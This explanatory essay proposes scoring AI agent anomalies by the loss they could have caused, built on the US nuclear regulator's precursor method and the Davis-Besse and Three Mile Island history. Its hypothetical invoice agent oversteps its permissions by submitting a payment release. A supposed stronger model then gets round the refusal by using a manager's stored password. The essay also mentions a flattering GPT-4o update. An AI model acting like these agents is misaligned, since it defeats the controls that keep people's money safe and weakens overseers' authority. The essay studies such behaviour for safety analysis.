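# Scoring minor AI anomalies by what they could have caused

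## What it means to rate an event by what it could have caused

Safety engineers in the nuclear, aviation and space industries study harmless failures as well as accidents, because a fault that does no harm one day may kill people on another. An escalation score applies this practice to AI by rating an event on how likely, or how severe, a worse outcome would have been under stated changes. The idea comes from the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates for reactor events using detailed models of each plant. The commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines the CCDP as the chance of reaching core damage, given the initiating event that occurred. No equally established equivalent exists for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software tools on their own.

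In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to match supplier invoices against payments. The agent may draft payment orders but not release them, and a clerk checks every released order in the morning before the bank sends the money. One night the agent misreads a credit note, concludes that a supplier has been underpaid by £40,000, and submits an order to release the payment. The payment system rejects the order because the agent's account isn't authorized to release money. The agent logs the rejection and moves on to the next invoice.

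Realised harm, the harm an event did cause, is zero here. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades incidents from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), and the refused order would be at the bottom of that scale, if it were graded at all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions of an AI incident also depend on harm that has occurred. Yet suppose that on another night someone has set up the agent's account wrongly, the clerk is in a hurry, and the company loses £40,000. A rating by realised harm scores the two nights very differently, though the agent did exactly the same thing on both. Such a rating does have the advantage that nobody has to imagine what might have happened, because the accounts show whether there was a loss.

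Rating an event by its realised harm can miss how dangerous it was, as two flights into Dulles airport near Washington show. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake but narrowly avoided the same mountain, and no harm resulted. United warned its own pilots, but, as the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) recounts, there was no channel for passing the warning to other airlines.

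### Anomalies, near misses and precursors

An anomaly is an event in which an AI system departs from what its operators meant or allowed it to do, whether or not it causes harm. A near miss is an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have caused one under other conditions. The refused payment order is both. An agent that files an invoice under the wrong month has produced an anomaly, but it is hard to think of conditions under which that error would have caused a loss.

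A precursor contains part of a sequence that leads to a severe accident. The National Academy of Engineering used the word broadly, for the conditions, events and sequences that come before an accident, while the nuclear regulator uses it only for events that score above a set threshold. Whether the refused order counts as a precursor depends on how the sequence could end. A large company can absorb a loss of £40,000, but the outcome may be much worse if the same agent also works on the account that pays the staff.

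Two safeguards stood between the order and the loss. A safeguard is anything that can stop an event from becoming an accident, such as a permission limit, a monitor, a human review or a backup.

### An event tree with two safeguards

Engineers usually set out such a case as an event tree. This diagram starts from the event that begins an accident sequence, called the initiating event, and splits at each safeguard into success and failure, with a probability on each branch. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the method as forward-looking, meaning that the analyst works from the event towards its possible outcomes. In an event tree for the invoice agent, with invented numbers, the permission limit fails one time in ten and the clerk misses one bad order in five.

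```
Agent submits a release order it has no right to submit
|
|-- Permission limit holds (0.9) ........... no loss          0.90
|
|-- Permission limit fails (0.1)
    |
    |-- Clerk catches the order (0.8) ...... no loss          0.08
    |
    |-- Clerk misses the order (0.2) ....... £40,000 lost     0.02
```

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the chance of each ending, and the three chances add up to 1. The event that caused no harm has a score of 0.02.

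One might object that the permission limit did hold, so that its chance of failure on that night was nil. But a single refusal is weak evidence about the next one. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, makes the point with a formula. The chance that an agent oversteps its limits at a given attempt is

e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt and b is the chance that the attempt, once made, takes effect. A blocked attempt leaves b above zero, because b is an average over what the boundary does and one refusal is one observation. The refusal does reveal something about a: this agent will try.

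Before a foam strike led to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, cameras had recorded foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions for which images existed. Because the earlier strikes had done no fatal damage, engineers and managers came to regard them as normal. NASA later tried out a procedure for grading shuttle anomalies that ruled out this reasoning. According to *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, a team could cite operating experience to prove that something can happen, but never to argue that it will not. This rule is stricter than statistics requires, since a limit that has blocked ten thousand orders deserves more trust than one that has blocked a single order. But most anomalies have only a small number of recorded cases, so being too strict is probably safer than being too lenient.

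The multiplication also assumes that the clerk's 0.2 is her chance of missing an order that has already slipped past the permission limit. If she skims the list because she trusts the limit, her chance of missing those orders might be 0.5, which raises the score from 0.02 to 0.05. Engineers call it a dependent failure when one safeguard's failure makes another's more likely, or when a shared cause defeats both. The National Academy of Engineering warned that risk models may wrongly treat two events as independent, and pointed out that records of precursors offer a check. If two safeguards fail together more often than the product of their separate rates predicts, the model is wrong to treat them as independent.

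### A stronger model, wider permissions, a missing safeguard

An escalation score for AI may be based on what the event could have caused if the model had been more capable, had broader permissions, or had faced one fewer working safeguard. Each change alters a different part of the tree.

| Case | What differs in the tree | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| The night as it was | Nothing | 0.02 |
| No clerk's check | "Clerk misses" goes from 0.2 to 1 | 0.10 |
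| No working permission limit | "Limit fails" goes from 0.1 to 1 | 0.20 |
| Account may release payments | The first split disappears and new actions open up | 0.20 for this order alone |
| More capable model | A new branch follows the refusal | 0.074 |

Removing a safeguard is the easiest change to compute, because the analyst sets one branch to failure and leaves the rest alone. The results also show which safeguard was lowering the score more. The score rises tenfold without the permission limit and fivefold without the clerk.

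Broader permissions change which actions the agent can take. For this one order the calculation still gives 0.20, the same as for a broken limit, but the tree no longer covers everything the agent could do. An account that can release payments may also be able to edit a supplier's bank details, and the clerk, who checks amounts, might never see that change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive tool access among the conditions that lead to incidents. It mentions an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended system changes and left the computer unusable, which read-only access would have prevented.

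A more capable model changes the probability and the size of the next harmful step. The invoice agent stopped when the payment system refused its order. Suppose a stronger model responds to a refusal by searching the company's files, and in three cases out of ten finds a manager's stored password and uses it to release the order. The order then gets past the permission stage with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The clerk misses a fifth of those orders, so the probability of getting past both checks is 0.074. The stronger model might also increase the harm by bundling twenty payments into one order. Repeated attempts alone can also raise the probability a lot. In one of Bouke's calculations, an agent has a 1% chance at each attempt of overstepping its limits and a 1% chance of finishing the job properly, and it keeps trying until one of these happens. Over ten attempts, the chance of overstepping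 reaches 9.2%.

Greater capability can also reduce risk. A stronger model might read the credit note correctly, so that no order goes out. The score excludes this effect because it is calculated on the assumption that the initiating event has happened. If the stronger model makes the original mistake a tenth as often, the company's expected number of losses falls by more than half, even though the score of each event has nearly quadrupled.

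Training acts mainly on a in Bouke's formula and permissions mainly on b, but Bouke cautions that this split is not causal. What an agent attempts depends on what its surroundings offer and on which attempts they have already blocked. With wider permissions, the invoice agent may attempt things it never attempted before, so an analyst who changes b but keeps the old a makes an error of unknown size.

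### Replaying the same system or altering it

The 0.02 and the 0.074 measure different things. For the nuclear figure, analysts keep the plant and the day's failures as they were and ask what could have happened if more equipment had failed. The 0.02 is the same kind of figure, since it keeps the agent, the account and the clerk the same and varies only luck. The 0.074 is for a different system, because it concerns a company that has installed another model.

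In practice, they differ in whether anyone can check the number. If the company collects a thousand refused or released orders like this one, each with a score of 0.02, about twenty should have ended in a loss. If ninety did, the scores are wrong and can be corrected. Core damage is far too rare for such a count, but the probabilities on the branches still come from records. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how the programme's first analysts used observed failures and an estimate of how often tests and real events had called on a safety function to calculate its chance of failing. The company's logs hold no such record for the 0.3 in the stronger model's branch, because the stronger model never worked there. Someone must either guess that number or run the stronger model through the same scenario many times and count the outcomes.

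Imagining an event without a safeguard can mean either replaying the event or changing the system. If the clerk might have been ill that night, setting her branch to failure replays the event using a number already on the tree. If the company permanently abolishes the morning check, it has changed the system, and other people may change their habits in response.

The altered question is still reasonable, because companies replace the models behind their agents far more often than utilities replace reactors, and a perfect replay score for last year's agent may describe a system nobody runs any more. NASA faced a version of this problem, and its procedure, which started from the nuclear regulator's method, kept the two questions in separate steps. In pilot sessions at the Johnson Space Center, teams first graded the anomaly as observed, asking how likely its mechanism was to produce a serious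 failure and how likely that failure was to end in severe consequences. Then they "generalized" by asking whether the same mechanism could act elsewhere in the shuttle, or more strongly. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* says this step would be "almost entirely speculative" without an understanding of the mechanism.

This condition is hard to meet for AI. The invoice agent may read credit notes badly, in which case the danger extends to other documents. Or it may tend to continue tasks beyond its permissions, in which case the danger extends to every task blocked by an access restriction. The log entry is the same in both cases, and even the developer may be unable to tell which explanation is right. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could offer only a hypothesis about which training changes had combined to cause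 it, as Ezell and colleagues note. A score for a more capable model is uncertain for the same reason, so it should be reported separately alongside the replay score, with the change it assumes stated.

### Ranking, reporting and estimating total risk

How good the numbers must be depends on how people use them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs its plant risk models for several purposes. A quick assessment within several days helps the agency decide how heavily to inspect after an event, while the precursor programme takes longer and produces a more refined estimate.

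Deciding what to investigate first requires only a ranking, which stays the same even if every score is five times too low. NASA's teams used qualitative grades, though they required at least two types of evidence before anyone could call an outcome unlikely. An AI company with two hundred anomalies and three investigators could do this today, provided that the errors in its scores don't vary too much from one event to the next.

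A reporting threshold needs to be clear enough that two people applying it independently would report the same events. Other industries often set one without using probabilities. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites an American aviation rule that requires operators to report the failure of an internal turbine part if it throws debris anywhere but out of the exhaust, whether or not anyone is harmed. A threshold based on a score is harder to apply consistently, because events scored 0.02 and 0.03 may fall on opposite sides of it by chance. Serious events can be missed if the threshold is too high or buried in false alarms if it is too low, and the National Academy of Engineering doubted that a reportable precursor can be precisely defined for an immature technology.

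*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is an AI proposal that comes fairly close to an escalation score. It tested eight criteria on ten incidents, including a database exposure on a platform for AI agents. The exposure's realised severity was 2 to 3 on a five-point scale and its potential severity was 4 to 5, and a near-miss criterion flagged it for an alert. That criterion does not include a probability. No published AI scheme appears to calculate a score for a single event by tracing it from the initiating event through each safeguard.

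Estimating total risk is by far the most demanding use. An error shared by all the scores carries into their sum even if it leaves their ranking unchanged, and the sum also requires a count of how often each kind of event occurs. Even the nuclear programme changed its selection criteria and models so often that Sattison thought it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from its reports. For AI, the count itself is missing. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, and in 20 of the 22 public incidents that Bouke audited, the agent's surroundings had let the out-of-scope action take effect. Orders that a payment system refuses mostly stay in company logs, where outsiders cannot count them.

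## How the US nuclear regulator scores reactor events

The operator of an American nuclear plant must report certain failures to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), including many that did no harm, whereas a company may keep its AI agent's refused payment orders in a private log. Through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, the NRC picks out the reported events that could have led to something worse and calculates a probability of reactor core damage for each.

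The idea came from a review of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the commission published in 1975. The study used event trees to estimate how often reactors would have severe accidents. The review group, usually called the Lewis Committee, recommended in 1978 that analysts apply the same methods to "potentially significant sequences and precursors, as they appear", with peer review of the results. Coyne (2024), in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*, traces the recommendation partly to doubts about whether the study had covered every accident sequence. Analysts can only estimate probabilities for the sequences they think of, and a real event may follow one they missed.

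The accident at Three Mile Island followed in 1979. A special inquiry concluded that both the utilities and the commission had to evaluate operating experience systematically across the whole industry. The programme began that year, and its first report reviewed events from 1969 to 1979. *Risk Assessment in Event Evaluation* (Smith, Kelly and colleagues, 2016) dates that report to 1982. In 1998 the commission moved the programme to its research office and asked that it remain independent of the staff who license plants.

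### From an event report to a score

Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor to the commission, first compares each report with a list of criteria. A report goes forward if it describes a reactor shutdown with complications, a serious initiating event such as a burst pipe, or the loss of a safety system. It also goes forward if the operator's own calculation puts the probability of core damage at one in a million (10⁻⁶) or higher, which is the programme's basic threshold for a precursor. Reviewers can also send forward an event that meets none of these criteria if, from experience, they think it could have led to core damage.

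The commission publishes the results every year, most recently in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), released on 16 June 2026. According to the previous edition, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators issued 165 event reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24 and identified nine precursors, counting a diesel generator fault at the Susquehanna plant twice because it affected two reactors. The tenth precursor of the year, a diesel failure at the Waterford plant in October, came from an inspection, and the operator had issued no event report about it.

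An analyst at the commission can often reject a report after a rough calculation, if the result stays below the threshold even on pessimistic assumptions about how badly the equipment failed and for how long. Some reports need no calculation. At the Dresden plant, for example, staff found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system and declared the system inoperable. An engineering evaluation later showed that the system would have worked, so the event was not a precursor.

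Equipment that breaks a rule therefore counts as failed only if it would not have done its job. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook for these analyses, gives the example of a diesel generator that should take up its load within 10 seconds but takes 20. The operator may have to report this, but the analyst doesn't count it as a failure if 20 seconds is soon enough to deal with the accidents in the model.

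Events that remain after this stage get a detailed analysis with a risk model of the particular plant. The model combines event trees with fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. The generic model that Smith and colleagues describe for one common type of reactor has 29 event trees, 250 fault trees and 2,144 accident sequences. The analyst compares the event with the plant's model, adds anything relevant that the model lacks, enters the failures that occurred and calculates a first result. After that, the analyst considers whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or found another way to cool the reactor.

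The commission counts a spare system, such as one for feedwater, in an event's score only if it was in place at the time of the event. The operator must also have had written procedures, trained staff and enough time to use it.

A second analyst and a branch chief review every evaluation, including those that end in rejection. Analyses that score above the threshold also go to the division's managers and then to the plant's operator, who has 30 days to comment. Before 2024, the commission sent operators only the analyses that scored 10⁻⁴ or more. Operators have access to the commission's model of their own plant, so they can repeat the calculation and dispute particular assumptions.

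### Failures stay failed, and successes keep their odds

If a component failed during the event, the analyst sets its failure to TRUE in the software, which makes the failure certain. A component that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing. The NRC handbook calls this the "failure memory approach". If successes were treated as certain too, every harmless event would score zero, because something always worked.

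In an invented example, a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. Engineers call this a loss of offsite power, and it is dangerous because the plant needs electricity to keep cooling the reactor after shutdown. The plant has two backup diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling. The first fails to start, but the second starts normally, and the grid connection returns a few hours later with nothing damaged.

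To score the event, the analyst leaves the first diesel failed and asks what else would have had to go wrong. The second diesel fails with a probability of 0.05. A steam-driven feedwater pump, which can cool the reactor without the diesels, fails with a probability of 0.02. The chance that nobody restores power in time is 0.1. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 10⁻⁴.

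Had both diesels started, each would keep its 0.05 and the score would be twenty times lower.

| Treatment of the event | First diesel fails | Second diesel fails | Feedwater fails | Power not restored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diesel failed, second worked | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Both diesels worked | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| First failed, second's success counted as certain | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 |

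A real plant model has more paths than this, since a plant whose feedwater pump works may still run down its batteries, but the pattern is realistic. In February 1996, a transformer at the Catawba 2 reactor shorted out in a storm and cut off the reactor's outside power. A breaker that should have connected one of the diesels failed to close, and operators closed it after two hours and 25 minutes. The programme scored the event at 2 × 10⁻³.

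The invented plant's scores also leave out dependent failures, which could arise if the same crew maintained both diesels or the same supplier delivered bad fuel. In the handbook's example, a plant has three diesels and any one of them is enough. The total chance that a given diesel fails to keep running is 0.02678. Records of past failures supply three shares: α₁ = 0.986 for failures that involve one diesel, α₂ = 0.011 for two and α₃ = 0.00348 for all three. From these the analyst derives Q₁, the chance that a given diesel fails alone (0.0264), Q₂, the chance that a given pair fails from a shared cause (0.000147), and Q₃, the same for all three (0.0000932). Before any failure, the chance of losing all three diesels with a shared cause involved is

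3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃ = 1.05 × 10⁻⁴.

After one diesel has failed, it becomes

α₁Q₂ + α₂Q₁ + α₃ = 3.9 × 10⁻³.

One observed failure raises the probability by a factor of 37. Nearly 90% of the new probability comes from α₃, the chance that the observed failure is the rare kind that disables all three machines.

Operators often respond by testing the other diesels to show that they run. Under the handbook, such tests don't lower the score. A shared failure remains very unlikely even after the increase, so the tests would normally succeed whether or not the plant had a shared weakness. This is a sensible way to treat a single passed test, just as one refused payment order is little evidence that the next will be refused. It is harder to defend after a thorough investigation has found the exact cause and ruled it out elsewhere. The handbook allows exceptions, for example where components that look identical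 in the model differ in a way that matters, but says they should be extremely rare.

The method raises the failure probability of machines in the same group, such as the other diesels, but the handbook treats causes shared across different systems as beyond current practice. If poor maintenance has affected both the diesels and the feedwater pump, the failure probability for feedwater stays at 0.02 and the score is too low. Analysts can note this as an uncertainty and test the effect of a higher figure.

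Analysts have also based scores partly on circumstances that did not occur. In September 1979 the St. Lucie 1 reactor lost offsite power during Hurricane David and one of its diesel generators failed to start, but the reactor was already in cold shutdown. Analysts assumed a probability of 0.75 that the event could have happened with the reactor at power, and the score came to 3 × 10⁻³.

### When equipment fails and nothing happens

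Often no initiating event occurs at all. A monthly test reveals a dead diesel, and nobody knows how long it has been dead. A CCDP makes no sense here because there is no initiating event to start from. The analyst instead calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP), the extra risk that the plant ran while the equipment was out of action. For the invented plant, and counting only losses of offsite power, it is

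ΔCDP = frequency of losses × duration × (score with the fault − score without it).

Suppose the plant loses offsite power 0.03 times a year. One failed diesel raises the score of such a loss from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. If the fault lasts 30 days, the ΔCDP is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, well below the precursor threshold of 10⁻⁶. It would reach that threshold if the fault lasted roughly 128 days. In 2024, six of the precursors were faults in diesels or their supporting equipment that had lasted between 93 and 274 days.

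The score depends on how long the fault lasted as well as on the fault itself, and the analyst often has to estimate the duration. Under the handbook, if the diesel broke while the crew was shutting it down after its last successful test, the analyst counts the whole time since that test. If it could have broken at any moment since then, the analyst counts half. The analyst normally adds repair time in both cases and usually caps the total at one year. A design flaw present since the plant was built therefore scores the same as one present for a year, although the analyst should record the longer period alongside the score.

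Faults that overlap in time can be much worse than the same faults one after the other. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls them "windowed" events. In one of its examples, a diesel is unable to work for 15 days, and the other diesel is out for maintenance for seven of them. Applied to the invented plant, the eight days with only one diesel out add just 6 × 10⁻⁸. During the other seven days, a loss of offsite power would have left only the feedwater pump and the chance of restoring power, for a score of 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻³. Those seven days add 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, about eighteen times as much, which is enough to make the event a precursor.

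Overlapping safeguard outages add little to an event's score if they are very short. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar 2 closed the wrong valve and disabled one train of a cooling system while the other was out for maintenance, leaving the plant with neither for four minutes. That left almost no time for an initiating event to occur, and inspectors gave the mistake the lowest rating. A ranking based on the number of missing safeguards would put it near the top.

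The two faults in an overlap may appear in separate reports, so analysts search a plant's earlier reports, going back at most a year. Operators don't usually issue a report when a single train fails in a system that has several, so some overlaps don't appear in the reports. Analysts find some of these through inspection records and conversations with the commission's regional staff. They do not reopen a finished analysis if a later report reveals a second fault, but they check for the overlap when they analyse that later report.

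The commission has another procedure, the Significance Determination Process, for rating an operator's mistakes. The ratings are Green for an increase in risk below 10⁻⁶, White up to 10⁻⁵, Yellow up to 10⁻⁴ and Red from there upwards. The precursor programme uses these ratings when it can, as it did for most of the 2024 precursors, so many events have a colour instead of an exact score. But because the process rates one mistake at a time, it misses overlaps between faults with unrelated causes, and it can't rate an event in which the operator made no mistake. When a diesel failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, the commission concluded that no deficiency by the operator had caused it. Analysts for the precursor programme still scored the failure, at 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, and it counted as a precursor at both.

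### The thresholds and the fire at Waterford

An event with a ΔCDP of at least 10⁻⁶ counts as a precursor, one of at least 10⁻⁴ as an important precursor, and one of at least 10⁻³ as a significant precursor. If the reactor also shut down during the event, the analyst may need to calculate both measures and use the higher one as the result. The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress, including a yearly series on abnormal occurrences (e.g. *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). As of July 2024, the most recent event on its list of significant precursors was a badly corroded reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in 2002. The highest score on the list is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry that an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. A stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 scored 10⁻³, the minimum for the list. Three Mile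 Island isn't on the list because its core was actually damaged.

The lower threshold for initiating events varies by plant, because reactors shut down automatically for many ordinary reasons and at some plants even a fairly routine shutdown scores above 10⁻⁶. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, the threshold is 10⁻⁶ or the plant's score for a benchmark event, whichever is higher. In the benchmark event, the plant loses feedwater and the condenser, which together carry heat away from the reactor, and cannot restore them, but all its safety equipment is in order.

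An event at Waterford on 21 March 2024, seven months before the plant's diesel failure, shows the effect. A main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire damaged a second transformer, cutting the outside power supply to one of the plant's two trains of safety equipment, and a diesel generator took over. Valves that should have reduced the flow of feedwater switched to manual control, so too much cold water flowed in. The reactor cooled, and its falling pressure triggered a signal for emergency injection. Operators corrected the flow by hand, and the plant's fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes. The event scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's benchmark of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the analyst screened it out.

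Four months later South Texas 1 lost its offsite power and shut down. That event scored 4 × 10⁻⁶, less than the fire at Waterford, but it counted as a precursor because the benchmark for South Texas is lower. The programme's list of precursors can therefore leave out events that are riskier than some it includes. A plant-specific threshold is useful for finding events that are unusual for their plant, but when the purpose is to compare plants, it hides events at those where an ordinary shutdown is more dangerous. A national ranking has to use the scores themselves, including those of events that analysts rejected.

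The number of precursors is also a poor measure of the risk they represent. The programme identified 74 between 2015 and 2024, fewer than in any earlier ten-year period. According to the NRC, two of them, both losses of offsite power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. On average, each of those two carried more than sixty times the risk of each of the others. The annual total therefore depends heavily on whether one of these rare events occurred that year and whether the analysts scored it correctly. A factor-of-two error in all the other 72 scores would change the ten-year total less than the same error in the top two.

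### What supports the plant models

The scores would be little more than opinions without the models behind them. Coyne counts 67, which cover every operating reactor in the country. Their failure probabilities come from public averages for each type of component, which Idaho National Laboratory calculates from operating records that an industry institute collects. Where possible, the commission also compares its models with the more detailed ones that many plants have built, and investigates the differences. Engineering societies publish standards for such models, and peer reviewers check whether the plants' models meet them. AI developers have no comparable models of their agents or records of how often each safeguard fails.

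Analysing events also improves the models. An analysis may reveal that two systems depend on each other in a way the model had left out, or that the crew had another way to restore cooling, and the modellers can then add it. This answers part of the Lewis Committee's worry about missing sequences, since each new event tests whether the model covered it. The handbook draws on more than 900 precursors since 1969.

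One weakness of the scores is that an industry average understates the risk at a plant that maintains its diesels badly. Another is that the models can be out of date. In 2024 the staff were updating six of the 67 models a year, so a full round would take about eleven years. They planned to raise this to twelve a year, which would shorten a round to just over five years. The models also differ in the dangers they cover. Only 23 include fires inside the plant, and for the other plants analysts judge the fire risk from whatever studies exist. Scores for equipment faults have included earthquakes only since 2018 and high winds since 2020, so the same fault could score higher today than in 2015 even if nothing at the plant had changed.

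Human mistakes and bad management are even harder to model. According to the handbook, models capture an organisation's effect on safety mainly through the adjustment for shared causes of failure, "however approximate". If a plant's management has let several kinds of equipment decline at once, the scores will reflect it only slightly.

### Adding up the scores

Even if each score is a probability of core damage, there is a basic difficulty with treating the sum of the scores as the number of accidents one should have expected. Risk analysts including Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens, and Vicki Bier and Woojune Yi, have examined such precursor-based estimates as statistics. The difficulty follows from the rule about failures and successes, and the invented plant illustrates it.

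Suppose every probability in the plant's model is correct. An accident requires both diesels to fail, so the true chance of core damage in each loss of offsite power is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that the plant loses offsite power many times and each loss is scored by the rule, with the feedwater pump and the restoration of power always kept at their ordinary probabilities.

| What the diesels did | How often | Score | Contribution to the average |
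|---|---|---|---|
| Both worked | 0.9025 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One failed | 0.095 | 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both failed | 0.0025 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The average score is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly four times the true risk. The reason is a kind of double counting. A diesel that fails with probability p counts as 1 when it fails and still counts as p when it works, so its average contribution is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = p(2 − p),

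which is almost 2p for a small p. Each safeguard whose result the analyst observes and scores this way roughly doubles the sum. If the feedwater pump and the restoration of power went through the same treatment, the average would be about fourteen times too high.

The programme's defenders can rightly reply that the score of 10⁻⁴ for the night with one dead diesel is the correct probability of core damage if that failure occurred again and everything else were left to chance. The error appears only when the scores of separate events are added. Giving every loss of offsite power the same score of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would avoid it, but then a night with a dead diesel would rank no higher than a night when everything worked, and there would be no reason to study the events. Dividing out the excess would also correct the sum, and this is easy in the example because the probabilities are known. In a real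 plant the probabilities come from the model, so this correction relies on the same model that the precursors were supposed to test.

A diesel generator failure raises the score of its own event and also enters the industry records that later models use for their failure probabilities, so it can be counted twice. This hardly affects a ranking, because one more failure barely changes an industry average. But an analyst who wants to combine the precursors and the models into a single estimate of risk would have to count the evidence from each failure only once.

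The commission has dealt with one form of double counting. Its models already include a 1.48% chance that a diesel is out for maintenance, or about 32 hours in three months. If one diesel fails for three months and the other is out for maintenance for 15 hours of that time, this average already covers the overlap and the analyst adds nothing. If the maintenance lasts much longer than the average, as in the example with seven days out of 15, the analyst splits the period in two and sets the probability of maintenance to one while the diesel was out and zero for the rest. These values replace the average, which would otherwise count the same outage again.

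Other errors make the total too low. The sum of the precursors excludes every event below the threshold, including the fire at Waterford. In the 1970s and 1980s, analysts usually left out failures of a safety component if a backup was still available. Later experience showed that such failures can exceed 10⁻⁶, so the early counts are probably too low. However, the simple models used until 1992 may have overstated the risk of some events in the same years. The commission still thinks the long decline in precursors since 1969 reflects a real improvement in safety, but it advises against relying on the programme's data alone for that conclusion. This seems right, because the decline is large and can be compared with other evidence, whereas all of these errors could affect an estimate of the total risk in any one year.

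### Deliberate acts

The programme does not score security-related event reports. In 2024 inspectors issued a White finding over security at the Millstone plant, but the annual report excludes it because it was not connected to an increased risk of core damage. The programme's more than four decades of experience therefore do not cover sabotage or intrusion.

An event tree also works better for equipment failures than for an opponent. Apart from shared causes, a feedwater pump is no more likely to fail because the diesels are down. But an intruder who finds one door locked may try the next, so the chance that the second safeguard fails depends on what the intruder learned at the first. The stronger invoice agent, which looked for a manager's password after being refused, behaves more like the intruder than the pump, and the nuclear programme offers no worked example of how to score such behaviour.

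## The stuck valve at Davis-Besse and the accident at Three Mile Island

The nuclear scores should work best for equipment failures and honest mistakes, and two incidents in the 1970s provide a fairly direct test of them. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but caused no serious damage. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the accident wrecked much of the reactor core. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors.

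The relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. Water fills the lower part of the tank, and steam fills the upper part as a cushion that keeps the system's pressure steady. If the pressure rises too far, the relief valve opens to let steam out, then should close again. If it sticks open, operators can stop the flow with a second valve, the block valve.

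The reactor at Davis-Besse was six months old and running at about 9% of full power, and the plant was generating no electricity. At 9.34 pm a false signal from a control system called the SFRCS closed a feedwater valve, which cut off the water to one of the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor. According to the precursor programme's record of the event, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Its control circuit lacked a relay. The operators shut the reactor down, but pressure in the cooling system fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes.

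Within six minutes the water was boiling at the lower pressure. Steam formed in the cooling system and pushed water up into the pressurizer until the level there reached its maximum. Operators used that level to judge how much water the whole system held, so the system looked full while it was losing water. Apparently for this reason, they interfered with the emergency pumps that should have replaced the lost water. After 20 to 25 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open and stopped the leak by closing the block valve.

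The plant's owner then installed the missing relay, monitored the control system for false signals and planned extra alarms. These corrections all concerned equipment, and none included guidance for operators on when it was safe to cut back the emergency pumps.

### The same mistake near full power

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island was running near full power when its feedwater stopped. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have, but it did not close when the pressure fell. A light in the control room correctly showed that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

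The emergency pumps came on automatically. The water level in the pressurizer was high, and the operators had been trained to fear filling the tank completely, which would remove the steam cushion. They cut the flow from the pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. The leak lasted more than two hours. Much of the core was above the water for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. Investigators later concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps running.

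Both events involved the same valve fault, misleading water level and operator mistake. They differed in reactor power and in how long the operators took to find the open valve, so power alone may not explain why only one ended in core damage.

### Three warnings

Several engineers saw the danger before the accident at Three Mile Island. In January 1978 an official at the nuclear regulator pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. The next month a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked for clearer instructions to operators. He wrote in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly, and perhaps probably, have uncovered the core if the reactor had been at full power. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had also analysed how the pressurizer's water level could rise while the pressure fell. His analysis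 reached Babcock & Wilcox, the regulator and the regulator's advisory committee on reactor safety.

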